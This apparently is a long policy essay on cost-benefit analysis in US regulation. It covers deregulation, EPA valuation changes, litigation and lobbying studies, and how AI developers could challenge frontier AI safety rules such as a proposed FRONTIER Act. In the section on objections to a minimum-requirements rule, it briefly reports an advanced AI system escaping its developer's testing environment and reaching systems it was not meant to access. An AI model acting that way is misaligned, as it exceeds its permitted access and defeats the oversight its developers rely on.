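The Treasury, which mostly declared old tax guidance obsolete and did not issue or repeal any rules, accounted for $128.6 billion of the savings. Some of that guidance concerned provisions that Congress had repealed years earlier. The Department of Homeland Security claimed $47.7 billion, partly for rescinding security standards for chemical plants. The statute behind those standards had expired in July 2023, so it is unclear how much anyone was still spending to comply.

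Agencies issued 43 economically significant final rules in 2025, down from 129 in 2024. Because outgoing administrations hurry rules out, the center also compared 2025 with the first years of earlier presidential terms, when agencies issued 70 such rules under Biden, 54 under Obama and 23 in Trump's first term.

In July 2026 OIRA released its annual list of planned rules. It had skipped the usual spring edition (Dobkin 2026, *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda*). The administration projected $1.5 trillion in savings but said little about the ten-for-one target, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Plan needs a regulatory plan*. The institute, which favors deregulation, complains that OMB's annual report to Congress on the costs and benefits of regulation has not appeared for fiscal 2024, 2025 or 2026. The government is therefore publishing large estimates of the savings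 from repeals without the report that would compare them with the lost benefits.

### Air pollution without a dollar value

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. For decades, these had made up most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reports that an internal email applied the change to every proposal from the agency's air office.

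The change first appeared in the economic analysis for a rule on gas turbines. The EPA (2026) wrote there that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It said it would keep counting tons of pollution but would not put a money value on the effects until it was confident in its models. An EPA spokesperson told Axios that leaving out the dollar figure did not mean ignoring the harm (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026).

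The turbine rule set stricter limits for some turbines and looser limits for others, though news reports described it as a weakening. The EPA estimated that by 2032 the stricter limits would cut nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants, by 578 tons a year, while the looser ones would add 282 to 563 tons. It estimated that the looser limits would save $53 million to $106 million at a 3% discount rate and that the stricter ones would cost $19 million. It put no dollar value on the pollution added or avoided.

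The EPA was much more willing to estimate costs roughly. It lacked data on the controls that smaller turbines would probably use, so it used the cost of a different system and acknowledged that the result was probably too high. It also counted fuel savings over each new turbine's 30-year life but operating costs only through 2032, which makes the rule look cheaper than a consistent comparison would.

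*How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a rebuttal from the environmental economics institute Resources for the Future, says that the agency has published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades and that expert panels have repeatedly approved its methods. The EPA also suggested that benefits might be too uncertain to count where the air already meets national limits. The institute responds that those limits are a policy choice and that studies keep finding harm below them. It adds that the 2003 Circular A-4, the version now in force, calls for estimates that reflect the full range of possible outcomes.

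The EPA has one good point, which is that its usual shortcut applied an average benefit to every ton of pollution removed, even though a ton near a city does more harm than a ton in a desert. But that is a reason to report a wider range or model the particular plants, and the same problem affects rough cost estimates.

Courts have often accepted an agency's statement that it can't quantify a benefit. They may be less willing to do so here, because the EPA has a method it used for decades. Health groups can cite as precedent the SEC's loss over share buybacks, where commenters had suggested methods, and the Ninth Circuit's fuel-economy decision. The EPA will reply that it described the harm in words and never treated it as zero.

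### Whether review favors inaction

OIRA reviews the rules that agencies send it, so it usually has nothing to review when an agency decides not to act on a danger. Nicholas Bagley and Richard Revesz argued in *Centralized Oversight of the Regulatory State* (2006) that this arrangement makes sense only if agencies tend to regulate too much, and they found little reason to believe that. The companies that pay for a rule are usually better organized than the people it protects, so an agency may just as easily regulate too little.

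In *Regulatory Review, Capture, and Agency Inaction* (2013), Michael Livermore and Revesz argued that OIRA could help protect agencies from industry influence, since its staff work on many subjects and do not depend on any one industry. But an agency under that influence will often do nothing, and OIRA would not notice, so they proposed that it also review agencies' refusals of petitions for new rules. Revesz ran OIRA from 2023 and oversaw the new Circular A-4.

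The best-known defense of White House review comes from Christopher DeMuth and Douglas Ginsburg, who both ran OIRA under Reagan. Ginsburg later wrote the *Business Roundtable* opinion. In *White House Review of Agency Rulemaking* (1986), they argued that Congress gives each agency a narrow mission and that its officials succeed by pursuing it as far as they can, while only the president answers to everyone who benefits from a rule and everyone who pays for it. On this view, someone must be able to object if an agency proposes to spend $100 million preventing a death when another agency could prevent one for $1 million.

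Cost-benefit analysis has also led to stricter rules. In 1985 the EPA cut the lead allowed in gasoline by about 90%, after its economists showed that the health benefits and savings on car maintenance far exceeded the cost. Three years earlier the administration had considered loosening the limit. In 2001 OIRA began sending agencies "prompt letters" that suggested new rules. In one, it urged the Food and Drug Administration to finish a rule requiring trans fats on food labels, which the agency did in 2003.

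These examples show that cost-benefit analysis does not have to favor inaction, which is an answer to people who object to the method itself. They are a weaker answer to Bagley and Revesz, who object to what OIRA looks at. OIRA sent few prompt letters and never had to explain why it had not sent one.

A memorandum of October 21, 2025 tilted the process further toward deregulation. OIRA now has 28 days to review a deregulatory action and at most 14 to review the repeal of a rule the administration considers "facially unlawful", according to E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda*. New rules still have the ordinary 90-day limit. The memorandum also encouraged agencies to justify repeals with legal arguments rather than economic analysis, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*.

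Skipping the analysis makes some sense when an agency repeals a rule that exceeds its powers, because the rule's benefits can't make it lawful. But an agency can be wrong about its powers, and a memorandum can't relax the Administrative Procedure Act. Under *State Farm*, a court can still set aside a repeal that the agency has not reasonably explained, so agencies that skip the analysis to save time may lose more cases.

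### Bills to let courts enforce the duties

Two bills, both named the *Regulatory Accountability Act*, would write much of this system into the APA. The U.S. Senate version, introduced by Republicans James Lankford and Ron Johnson in May 2025, would require an agency making a major rule to consider alternatives, with three presumed to be enough, and generally to adopt the one with the greatest net benefits. Because the duty would be statutory, companies could ask a court to enforce it.

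Under the bill, an agency choosing among alternatives could count only benefits "within the scope of the statutory provision" behind the rule, and would also consider the cumulative burden of regulation. That wording could have excluded the indirect benefits of the 2012 mercury rule, which made up nearly all of the rule's measured value. An agency could choose a different alternative to gain additional benefits only if OIRA's head approved.

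The bill would also bar courts from reviewing anything OIRA's head does or fails to do under these provisions. An agency could not publish a major rule until OIRA finished its review, and the bill sets no time limit for that review. A company could therefore sue over an agency's cost-benefit calculations, but people waiting for a rule could not sue OIRA for delaying it.

Other provisions would make an agency's work easier to check. The agency would have to publish the studies and models it used, which would have prevented the dispute over the window-blind incident reports. It would also have to measure direct costs and benefits over equal periods, which the EPA failed to do for gas turbines. If another statute forbids considering cost, as the Clean Air Act does for national pollution limits, that statute would prevail.

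A 2017 version of the Regulatory Accountability Act had sponsors from both parties. Its critics objected mainly to a provision for trial-type hearings on disputed facts. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Who Opposes the (Revised) Regulatory Accountability Act?* notes that Lankford replaced those hearings with an extra round of comments. The revised bill still had no Democratic co-sponsors when the article was published in January 2026, and the article found no explanation for this. LegiScan's *US SB1708* (2025) lists no action since the bill went to committee on May 12, 2025, and LegiScan's *US HB3525* (2025) lists none on the House version since May 20.

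## What studies show about who benefits from these requirements

The bills before Congress would give companies, environmental groups and consumer groups a new ground for suing. Defenders of economic-analysis requirements expect both industry and these advocacy groups to use them against careless agencies. Critics think industry gains more, because it has more money, better data and more to lose from any one rule. Researchers have tested parts of the critics' claim by counting court decisions, public comments and White House meetings, and by measuring how long rulemaking takes.

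### Who wins in court

*Judicial Review of Agency Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Cecot and Viscusi, 2015) covers 38 federal appeals court decisions from 1985 to 2013 that dealt with an agency's cost-benefit analysis. Cecot and Viscusi found the cases by searching a legal database for phrases such as "regulatory impact analysis" and following up citations in the results. The courts accepted the whole analysis in almost 60% of the cases and criticized at least part of it in about 40%. Cecot and Viscusi concluded that judges could follow the economics, but that some examined the analyses much more closely than others.

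These percentages show how courts judged the analysis, not whether the rules survived. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit struck down a Food and Drug Administration rule requiring graphic warnings on cigarette packs. The judges applied free-speech law and relied on the agency's own estimate that the warnings would cut the smoking rate by 0.088 percentage points, an effect the agency could not distinguish from zero. The study classifies this as a case in which the court did not disapprove of the analysis, because the court believed the analysis and used it against the rule. (Viscusi had commented on the rule at the request of tobacco companies, as the article discloses.) The sample also omits trial-court decisions, including the two methane cases, and at least one important appeal, the annuity case that the SEC lost.

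In 2017 Reeve Bull and Jerry Ellig added a few cases to this sample and sorted the decisions by who had wanted what. Carrigan, Ellig and Xie (2019), in *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk*, report the results. Courts rejected every challenge to the analysis in 57% of the cases. Where they found fault, 44% of the decisions suggested that the agency had regulated too much and 56% that it had regulated too little. The underlying counts show roughly how each kind of challenger did:

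| Challengers | Court found fault | Court rejected every challenge | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted less regulation | 7 | 13 | 35% |
| Wanted more regulation | 9 | 3 | 75% |

The table leaves out five cases in which the agency defeated a mixed group of challengers.

The public side does better in these figures, but there are too few cases to support a firm conclusion. If courts were equally likely to fault an agency for doing too much or too little, nine or more of the 16 successful challenges would favor stricter rules about 40% of the time by chance. The cases are also concentrated in a few agencies. Four of the seven decisions for less regulation involved the SEC, and five of the nine for more regulation involved two Transportation Department agencies. A win may also change little. In a dispute that lasted more than ten years, safety advocates twice defeated rules on truckers'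 working hours, but the agency kept readopting the 11-hour daily driving limit they opposed.

How closely courts review an agency's economic analysis depends partly on the wording of the statute. Bull and Ellig (2019), in *Statutory Rulemaking Considerations and Judicial Review of Regulatory Impact Analysis*, read 33 appeals court opinions and found the strictest review where a statute listed particular costs and benefits or required the agency to choose a certain option, such as the least restrictive one. Where a statute only required the agency to "consider" costs or benefits, some courts were just as strict and others deferred almost completely.

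They also compared 130 expensive rules that executive agencies proposed between 2008 and 2013, using the Mercatus Center's scores for the quality of each analysis. Agencies analyzed the factors that a statute required more thoroughly than those it left out or ruled out. If a statute lists compliance costs in detail but mentions safety only in general terms, agencies will therefore probably analyze costs better than benefits, giving companies more material for challenging the rule in court. This is a correlation, though, and 33 opinions are too few to separate the effect of a statute's wording from differences between judges.

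Carrigan and colleagues followed 126 rules from the same period through the courts, which invalidated at least part of 23 of them. When an agency said it had used its economic analysis, each extra point on a quality scale from 0 to 20 was associated with a 3.7 percentage point lower chance of losing. For more than half of the rules, the agency did not say this, and quality made no measurable difference. Agencies with very poor analyses were more likely to lose if they said they had used them.

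The model uses more than 20 variables to explain only 23 losses, so its exact figures are fragile. It also counts losses on any legal ground and does not record who sued.

### Challenges to deregulation

Tallies of lawsuits against deregulation look much better for the public. The best-known one for the first Trump administration comes from the Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University, which Livermore and Revesz founded. In an early count in Brookings' *Trump's deregulatory efforts keep losing in court*, the administration had won one case and lost or abandoned 18, a success rate of 5%. Across eleven earlier studies, agencies had won 69% of the time on average. Early counts can evidently be misleading, since the institute's figure later rose to 17%, according to ABA Journal's *Trump administration wins only 36% of time before GOP-appointed judges*, and then to 23%, according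 to an analysis in Bloomberg Law.

Even the highest of these figures is very low. According to the ABA Journal, the administration won only 36% of its cases before judges appointed by Republicans, while four earlier presidents won 68% to 84% before judges appointed by their own party. In *Tired of Winning*, an article on the tally, Davis Noll argues that neither judges' politics nor the effect of appeals can explain the losses.

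Which cases to count is open to dispute. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Touts Winning Record, but Some Attorneys Dispute Its Numbers* reports that the EPA published its own, more favorable list, which included nearly two dozen cases that Davis Noll, who oversaw the tally, had left out. Some were duplicates or still pending, and in others the court had never reached the merits. In one of these, judges ruled that they could not review the EPA's decision to drop its "once in, always in" policy, which had kept large sources of toxic air pollution under strict standards permanently. Leaving out such cases makes sense in a study of how well agencies justify their decisions, even though the people who wanted to keep the policy lost.

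The institute had also filed briefs in several of the cases, as Davis Noll and Pries disclose, so it was not a neutral observer. Most of the losses are only indirect evidence about economic analysis. In the Bloomberg Law analysis, 78 losses were for lack of a reasoned explanation and 26 were for failures of notice and comment. A missing or one-sided cost estimate can be part of an unreasoned explanation, as it was in the first methane case, but many agencies lost for other reasons.

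Published counts for the second Trump administration mostly cover all kinds of executive actions, including deportations and mass layoffs. The administration lost 26 of 27 district court rulings in May 2025, according to Legal Planet's *Environmental Rollbacks* (2025). In a database that The Washington Times (2025) compiled up to that July, judges appointed by George W. Bush ruled against it 84% of the time, slightly more often than those appointed by Biden. But the Supreme Court sided with the administration in more than 75% of emergency applications over the previous year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tracking Trump in Court* (2025). These figures are weak evidence about deregulation, and some of the biggest repeals, including that of the 2024 mercury limits, came later.

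The broadest recent study covers all 1,872 major rules that agencies issued between 1996 and January 2021, most of which had an annual economic effect of at least $100 million. Challengers took about a fifth of them to court. Of the 320 rules that led to at least one court opinion, 49% survived intact, according to Notice & Comment. The survival rate fell from 63% for rules issued under Clinton to 31% for those issued under Trump. For Biden's rules, it was about 40% in early 2025, with many cases still pending. Agencies now lose more often than they did in the 1990s, and not only when they deregulate.

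The same study found that challengers sued over 76% of the EPA's major rules but only 18% of those from the Department of Health and Human Services, many of which set Medicare payments. The overall survival rate therefore depends heavily on the few agencies whose rules are most often challenged in court.

### Why win rates cannot settle the question

The rules challenged in court are an unrepresentative sample, because each side chooses which ones to fight. Suppose cancelling a rule would save an industry $50 million and a lawsuit costs $1 million. The industry should sue even with a one-in-five chance of winning, since its expected saving is $10 million. An advocacy group that can afford only two lawsuits a year will choose its strongest cases, where it might have a three-in-four chance. If the industry brings 20 suits in a year, it will win four on average, while the group will win one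 or two. The industry will have cancelled more than twice as many rules despite its lower win rate. This could explain much of the gap in Bull and Ellig's counts.

Even a win rate near 50% may be weak evidence of whether the law favors challengers. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein showed that if both sides have equal stakes and predict the result equally well, they will settle the clear cases and litigate the close ones. Plaintiffs will then win about half the time whether or not the law favors them. An agency can't settle a challenge to a rule as easily as a company settles a debt, and the stakes are often unequal, but challengers still have good reason to avoid hopeless cases.

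Agencies also adjust to the threat of a lawsuit before anyone files one. An agency might want a limit that would prevent 100 deaths a year but adopt one that prevents 40 because it expects to lose in court. If companies sue anyway and the court upholds the weaker rule, a tally of rulings will count the case as a victory for regulation, even though the threat of review led to 60 more deaths a year. Deterrence can also help the public, since an administration may give up a repeal that it could not defend, and a tally would miss that too.

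Counting court cases misses the rules that agencies never propose. After the asbestos decision, for example, the EPA gave up on chemical bans for many years, so courts had none to review. A researcher who looked only at court decisions might conclude that the problem had gone away.

### Comments, contacts and meetings

Win rates don't capture influence on a rule while an agency is still drafting it. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, examined more than 30 federal rules and nearly 1,700 comments on them from 1994 to 2001, comparing what commenters asked for with how each rule changed between the proposal and the final version. Businesses submitted more than half of the comments. Agencies tended to move toward what business commenters wanted, and more so when businesses made up a larger share of the comments. The paper found no similar influence for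 anyone else.

The Yackees chose low-profile rules, which consumer and environmental groups often ignore, so the pattern may be weaker for rules that make the news. Businesses may also have persuaded agencies because they knew more about the subject. That would still give industry an advantage, but it would not necessarily make the rules worse.

In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants, from the same program as the mercury rule. Using the EPA's public files, they found that industry had about 170 times as many informal contacts with the agency before a rule was proposed as public-interest groups did. Once the EPA published a proposal, industry submitted about 81% of the comments and public-interest groups about 4%. Roughly half of the rules received no comments from public-interest groups.

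A contact does not prove influence, and the EPA needs data from factories to write these rules. The files show only the contacts that officials recorded. But a group that first sees a rule when the EPA proposes it has missed the stage when the agency chooses its options and gathers its cost data, both of which shape the economic analysis.

Research on OIRA meetings finds a similar imbalance. In a 2003 study of White House review under Clinton and earlier presidents, law professor Steven Croley found that most outside meetings were with industry. Rules discussed at meetings were more likely to change, but he did not find that meetings with industry led to more changes than other meetings. In 2011 the Center for Progressive Reform, which favors stronger regulation, counted 1,080 meetings over about ten years. Industry made up 65% of attendees and public-interest groups 12%. OIRA generally meets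 with anyone who asks, so the imbalance partly reflects which groups have the staff to request meetings.

In 2015, Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee reached a less reassuring conclusion than Croley had. They studied more than 1,500 rules that had gone through White House review, using a statistical model that accounted for how groups choose which rules to lobby on. A rule was more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public-interest groups had. Their result deserves more weight than Croley's because their sample was larger and their method better suited to the question. Even so, a change to a draft rule does not always weaken it, and a group may ask for a meeting because it already expects OIRA to agree.

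Lobbying OIRA does not seem to replace going to court. Carrigan and colleagues found that the more meetings OIRA held on a rule, the more likely a court was to invalidate part of it later. They suggest that many meetings are a sign of opposition, and that the opponents may go on to sue.

All these studies find that industry takes part far more often than the public, and they disagree mainly about how much it gains by doing so. None isolates the effect of economic-analysis requirements. Companies would probably comment more than public-interest groups under any procedure, but a duty to estimate costs makes company figures harder to ignore, as the window-blind case showed. The argument that industry gains more from these duties therefore rests mainly on what happens before a lawsuit, and the court studies neither confirm nor refute it.

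### Delay and retreat

Many administrative lawyers believe that court review and other procedures have made rulemaking so slow and risky that agencies avoid it, a problem they call ossification. The best-known evidence comes from the car-safety agency that lost *State Farm*. *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, covers the agency's history using agency documents, court cases and interviews. Congress created the program in 1966 to make carmakers build safer cars. The program issued many standards in its first years, but by the mid-1970s it had largely turned to recalls of defective vehicles.

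Mashaw and Harfst attribute much of this retreat to the courts. In 1972 the Sixth Circuit blocked an early airbag requirement because the agency had not specified its crash-test dummy precisely enough. In 1978 the Ninth Circuit suspended a brake standard for heavy trucks after deciding that the agency needed more evidence that the brakes were reliable. The agency had to prove that its predictions about new equipment were sound to defend a standard, but it could usually win a recall case just by showing that a significant number of parts had failed. Mashaw and Harfst doubted that recalls saved many lives, because defects cause only a small share of crashes.

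Other pressures pushed the agency away from rulemaking. Drivers hated a 1970s device that kept a car from starting until they fastened their seatbelts, and Congress banned the agency from requiring it. Presidents worried about inflation and the health of the car industry. A history of one agency cannot separate these causes from the effect of court review. The agency's early defeats in court were also about testing and feasibility, not cost-benefit analysis.

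The Yackees tested for ossification in a 2012 study of Interior Department rules from 1950 to 1990. They measured how many rules the department issued and how quickly it finished them, and found only limited evidence that added procedures had slowed it down. An earlier study of theirs, which covered many agencies in more recent decades, reached a similar conclusion. One possible reason, according to Carrigan and colleagues, is that careful analysis takes time at first but can save time later if it helps a rule survive in court.

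The choice of department matters because the Interior Department issues many routine rules, such as limits on how many migratory birds hunters may shoot. Carrigan and colleagues note that these rules are seldom controversial, and no court overturned any in their sample. A count of rules gives a hunting limit the same weight as a truck-brake standard. Measuring the time from proposal to final rule also leaves out any delay before the proposal, such as the silica rule's long wait at OIRA.

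Mashaw and Harfst may therefore be right about contested safety standards even if the Yackees are right about rulemaking as a whole. In a 2017 follow-up, Mashaw and Harfst found that the car-safety agency was issuing rules again, but that many of them required equipment carmakers were already installing. Such rules take little time to write and rarely end up in court, so they would count as successes in a study of speed or win rates. To measure the effect of economic-analysis requirements more directly, researchers would have to compare similar products regulated with and without them. They can do this at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, where Congress has exempted infant products from the cost findings.

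## How AI developers could use cost-benefit duties against safety rules

Courts have not yet ruled on a federal safety rule for frontier AI models. How a developer could use an economic-analysis requirement against a safety measure depends first on who made the measure. An agency has to justify a rule on a record, but a legislature does not have to justify a statute that way. If a president only asks companies to cooperate, a court has very little to review.

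### State statutes

Three state laws impose safety duties on frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. The RAISE Act imposes similar duties.

Developers cannot have these laws struck down on the ground that the legislature skipped a cost-benefit analysis, so they have to rely on constitutional arguments. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a case about cable television, Justice Thomas wrote that a legislature's choice may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". An agency that defended a rule that way would lose under *State Farm*.

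One is preemption, meaning that federal law overrides conflicting state law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. But an executive order cannot displace a state statute by itself, and Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI that would.

The free-speech argument is more promising for developers, because these laws require companies to publish statements about risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. The court thought this forced them to express opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could argue that an assessment of catastrophic risk is also an opinion. California would reply that the company is describing its own product and safety practices, and that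 courts more readily uphold requirements to disclose facts in commerce.

Developers could also argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce, but *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made that argument harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, and nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. The Supreme Court held that a law is not invalid merely because it changes how businesses elsewhere operate. Most of the justices kept an older test, under which a court can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. This is the closest thing to a cost-benefit test for a state statute, but the challenger has to prove that the burden clearly exceeds the benefits. Justice Gorsuch and two colleagues doubted that judges could make such a comparison. A law that mostly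 requires documents and incident reports would be hard to defeat this way, since the companies it covers spend billions of dollars on their models.

### A voluntary framework

On June 2, 2026, the president signed Executive Order 14409, which asks frontier developers to give the government access to certain models before release. Earlier drafts had set the access period at 90 days. The final order cut it to 30 and expressly rejected mandatory licensing, according to a summary by the law firm Akin, *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). CyberScoop reports that industry figures and David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, had lobbied against the earlier drafts. The industry thus won its main concession before there was an order to challenge in court.

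A developer that still disliked the arrangement would struggle to sue. The APA covers only agencies, and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not one. Courts can normally review an agency's action only if it settles someone's rights or obligations, which a voluntary program does not do on its face. Judges sometimes treat a supposedly optional policy as binding if the agency does. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) describes the order's framework as a de facto licensing system. But as of mid-October the administration had not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. A developer would have to show that refusing to take part had consequences, while suing a government whose goodwill it needs.

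### California's rules on automated decisions

When a state legislature leaves the details of a law to an agency, those details lose some of the protection they would have in a statute. California requires its agencies to prepare a detailed economic assessment of any regulation with an economic impact above $50 million in a 12-month period. Agencies must send the assessment to the Department of Finance for comment, and courts enforce the duty. In *Western States Petroleum Association v. Board of Equalization* (2013), the California Supreme Court found that a property-tax rule for oil refineries was within the board's power but struck it down because the board had not adequately assessed its economic impact.

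The California Privacy Protection Agency had to meet this requirement when it wrote rules on automated decisions, such as those made by software that screens job applicants. Voters created the agency in 2020 and told it to give people the right to get information about such systems and to opt out of them. In 2024 it proposed the rules as part of a package that also covered cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. In its economic assessment, the agency estimated that the whole package would directly cost California businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year.

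Business groups centered their campaign on that number. The California Chamber of Commerce quoted it repeatedly, and a consultancy working for the chamber argued that the true cost was higher. Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had led the 2020 ballot campaign, voted against starting the formal rulemaking because he thought the rules went too far. In April 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom warned the agency in a letter about costs and unintended consequences.

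In May, the board narrowed the rules, which had covered software that substantially helps a person make a decision, to cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. It also dropped behavioral advertising from the automated-decision rules, removed a right to opt out of having one's data used to train such systems, and deleted the references to artificial intelligence. Staff estimated that the changes would cut the first-year cost of the automated-decision rules from $834 million to $143 million, and that 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. The board adopted the package in July 2025.

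No court ruled on the assessment. It mainly gave opponents an official figure to cite to the board and the governor. The board may still have been right to narrow the rules, because an assessment is supposed to reveal requirements that cost more than they are worth. But the agency could put a price on compliance much more easily than on an unfair rejection by software, so the published totals reflected little of what people would lose under the narrower rules.

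### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. It followed their broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which industry, labor and civil-society groups had all opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

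The House referred the new bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and a September copy of LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, was pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

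The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days from enactment to finish three sets of rules. The most important would set minimum requirements for the safety framework that each large frontier developer must publish and follow. (A large developer is one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years.) Another would cover the licensing of private verifiers, and the third would define what counts as a major change to a model or framework. All three would have to go through the APA's ordinary notice-and-comment process.

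That timetable would make a careful economic analysis very difficult. The Consumer Product Safety Commission took almost 11 months to turn its proposed blind rule into a final one, even though it had an established staff and was regulating a familiar product. OIRA may take 90 days to review a significant proposal and another 90 to review the final rule, which would use up the whole 180 days. The Under Secretary would also have to build an office first. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates this position in a single line of its definitions. If the office skipped public comment to save time, developers would have an even easier objection, because courts rarely accept a deadline alone as a reason to skip it.

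The bill does not expressly require the Under Secretary to weigh the costs of the framework rule. A developer would probably cite *Michigan v. EPA* to argue that the word "appropriate" requires considering cost. But the bill uses that word only where it tells the Under Secretary to update the rules "as appropriate" and, after a yearly review, to make changes that are "necessary or appropriate". The first version of the rule is mandatory, so the Under Secretary could argue, as the SEC did successfully over conflict minerals, that Congress had already decided a rule was worth having. Later changes would be easier to attack for ignoring cost.

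The Under Secretary would be unwise to ignore cost even for the first rule. All nine justices in *Michigan* accepted some general duty to consider it, and if the rule were expensive enough, Executive Order 12866 would require a cost-benefit analysis anyway, which would become part of the record.

A different part of the bill does require a comparison of benefits and risks, but for models rather than rules. Private verifiers would have to judge whether a developer's safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would pass without safeguards. A safeguard that cost $100 million and halved the risk would reduce the expected loss by $5 billion, but this test would not require it. A developer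 could cite the definition containing this test to argue that the verification rules may not demand more. The Under Secretary's best reply is that the definition does not appear in the provision on minimum framework requirements, so Congress did not limit those requirements in the same way.

The bill would also let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that determine which companies it covers. Before raising one, the Under Secretary would have to consider the expected effect on regulated companies, which is the closest the bill comes to requiring economic analysis for a rule. A company just above a threshold could use this factor to argue for an increase. The thresholds should cover the models that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, but the Under Secretary could not lower any of them, even if better algorithms let companies build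 equally dangerous models with less computing power.

### Objections to a minimum-requirements rule

Suppose Congress passes the bill and the Under Secretary requires each large developer to run specified tests for dangerous capabilities, and to hold back a model until its safeguards pass. The office estimates the cost at $200 million a year. A well-advised developer would search the analysis for missing costs and inconsistent forecasts, as the challengers in *Business Roundtable* did.

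A challenge would probably begin with the baseline. Large developers already test their models, and section 4 of the bill would itself require them to publish risk thresholds and explain how they use them. If the office credits its rule with all the safety benefits of testing, it is counting benefits that would exist anyway. The office can avoid this by describing each company's current practice and claiming only what the rule adds. That would lower the estimated costs as well as the estimated benefits.

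The cost of delay would cause more trouble. If a new model earns $500 million a month, holding it back for two weeks could cost its developer about $250 million, which is more than the office's estimate for the whole industry. Only the developer knows its revenue and release plans. The office could reply that the developer would still earn much of this money later, and that a sale lost to a competitor moves money between companies without making society poorer. The cost to society is what users lose by waiting. The office should estimate that cost as a range and use its proposal to ask companies for their figures, so that the record shows which companies declined to provide them.

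The developer would then argue that no one has shown that the required tests prevent catastrophes. The office would have some evidence of danger. In a July 2026 press release from Rep. Trahan, a supporter of the bill cited an advanced AI system that had just escaped its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was not supposed to touch. The incident shows one way that control can fail, but not how often a failure would kill people or how many failures a test would catch. Better data would take time, because the bill gives the Under Secretary the same 180 days to set up a system for reporting incidents. If the office relied on confidential reports, it might also repeat the mistake that helped get the blind rule struck down.

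The office's best answer here is to admit what it cannot measure and explain, step by step, which capability the test detects, what a person or system could do with that capability, and which safeguard would follow. The D.C. Circuit accepted that kind of explanation from the derivatives regulator in 2013. The office would still have to answer any commenter who proposed a workable way to measure the benefit.

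A developer would also propose milder alternatives, such as letting each company choose its own tests or applying the rule only to models above a higher threshold. The bill does not require the least burdensome rule, so the office would not have to make the kind of exhaustive comparison that defeated the asbestos ban. But under *State Farm* it would have to address the obvious alternatives. If it rejected company-chosen tests because companies would choose easy ones, it would need examples of companies doing so.

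The asbestos case suggests another objection, that if the rule delays American models, some users may substitute foreign or freely downloadable models with weaker safeguards. The office could reply that the bill covers any company in interstate or foreign commerce that trains a large enough model, wherever it is based. But the bill would be hard to enforce against a developer with no offices in the United States, and impossible to enforce against copies already on people's computers. The office would therefore need at least a rough estimate of how many users would switch.

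Finally, the office would be writing three related rules at once. In 2025 the Fifth Circuit faulted the SEC for analyzing two overlapping rules as if one of them did not exist. The Under Secretary could prevent that objection with a single economic analysis covering all three, though a delay to one rule would then delay the others.

### What a break-even calculation can prove

No one has a reliable estimate of the yearly chance that an AI system will cause a catastrophe. An agency can instead use break-even analysis, which calculates how likely the harm must be for the rule's benefits to equal its costs. OMB's Circular A-4 recommends this method when an agency cannot quantify important benefits.

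The formula is short:

required yearly probability = yearly cost ÷ (share of risk removed × loss)

The figures below are illustrative. If the rule costs $200 million a year and halves the risk of a $1 billion loss, the calculation is:

$200 million ÷ (0.5 × $1 billion) = 0.4

The rule breaks even only if the disaster has a 40% chance of happening each year without it. If the disaster would instead kill a million people, and the agency values a statistical life at $13 million, the loss is $13 trillion, and the same rule at the same cost breaks even at a yearly probability of about 1 in 32,500.

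| Assumed disaster | Value of the loss | Yearly probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51 deaths | $663 million | 60% |
| $1 billion in property damage | $1 billion | 40% |
| 10,000 deaths | $130 billion | 1 in 325 |
| 1 million deaths | $13 trillion | 1 in 32,500 |

The first two disasters in the table are roughly the smallest that the FRONTIER Act would treat as catastrophic, since its threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The agency would use the last row of the table, but a developer would use the first two, because they come from the statute, and conclude that the rule is absurdly expensive.

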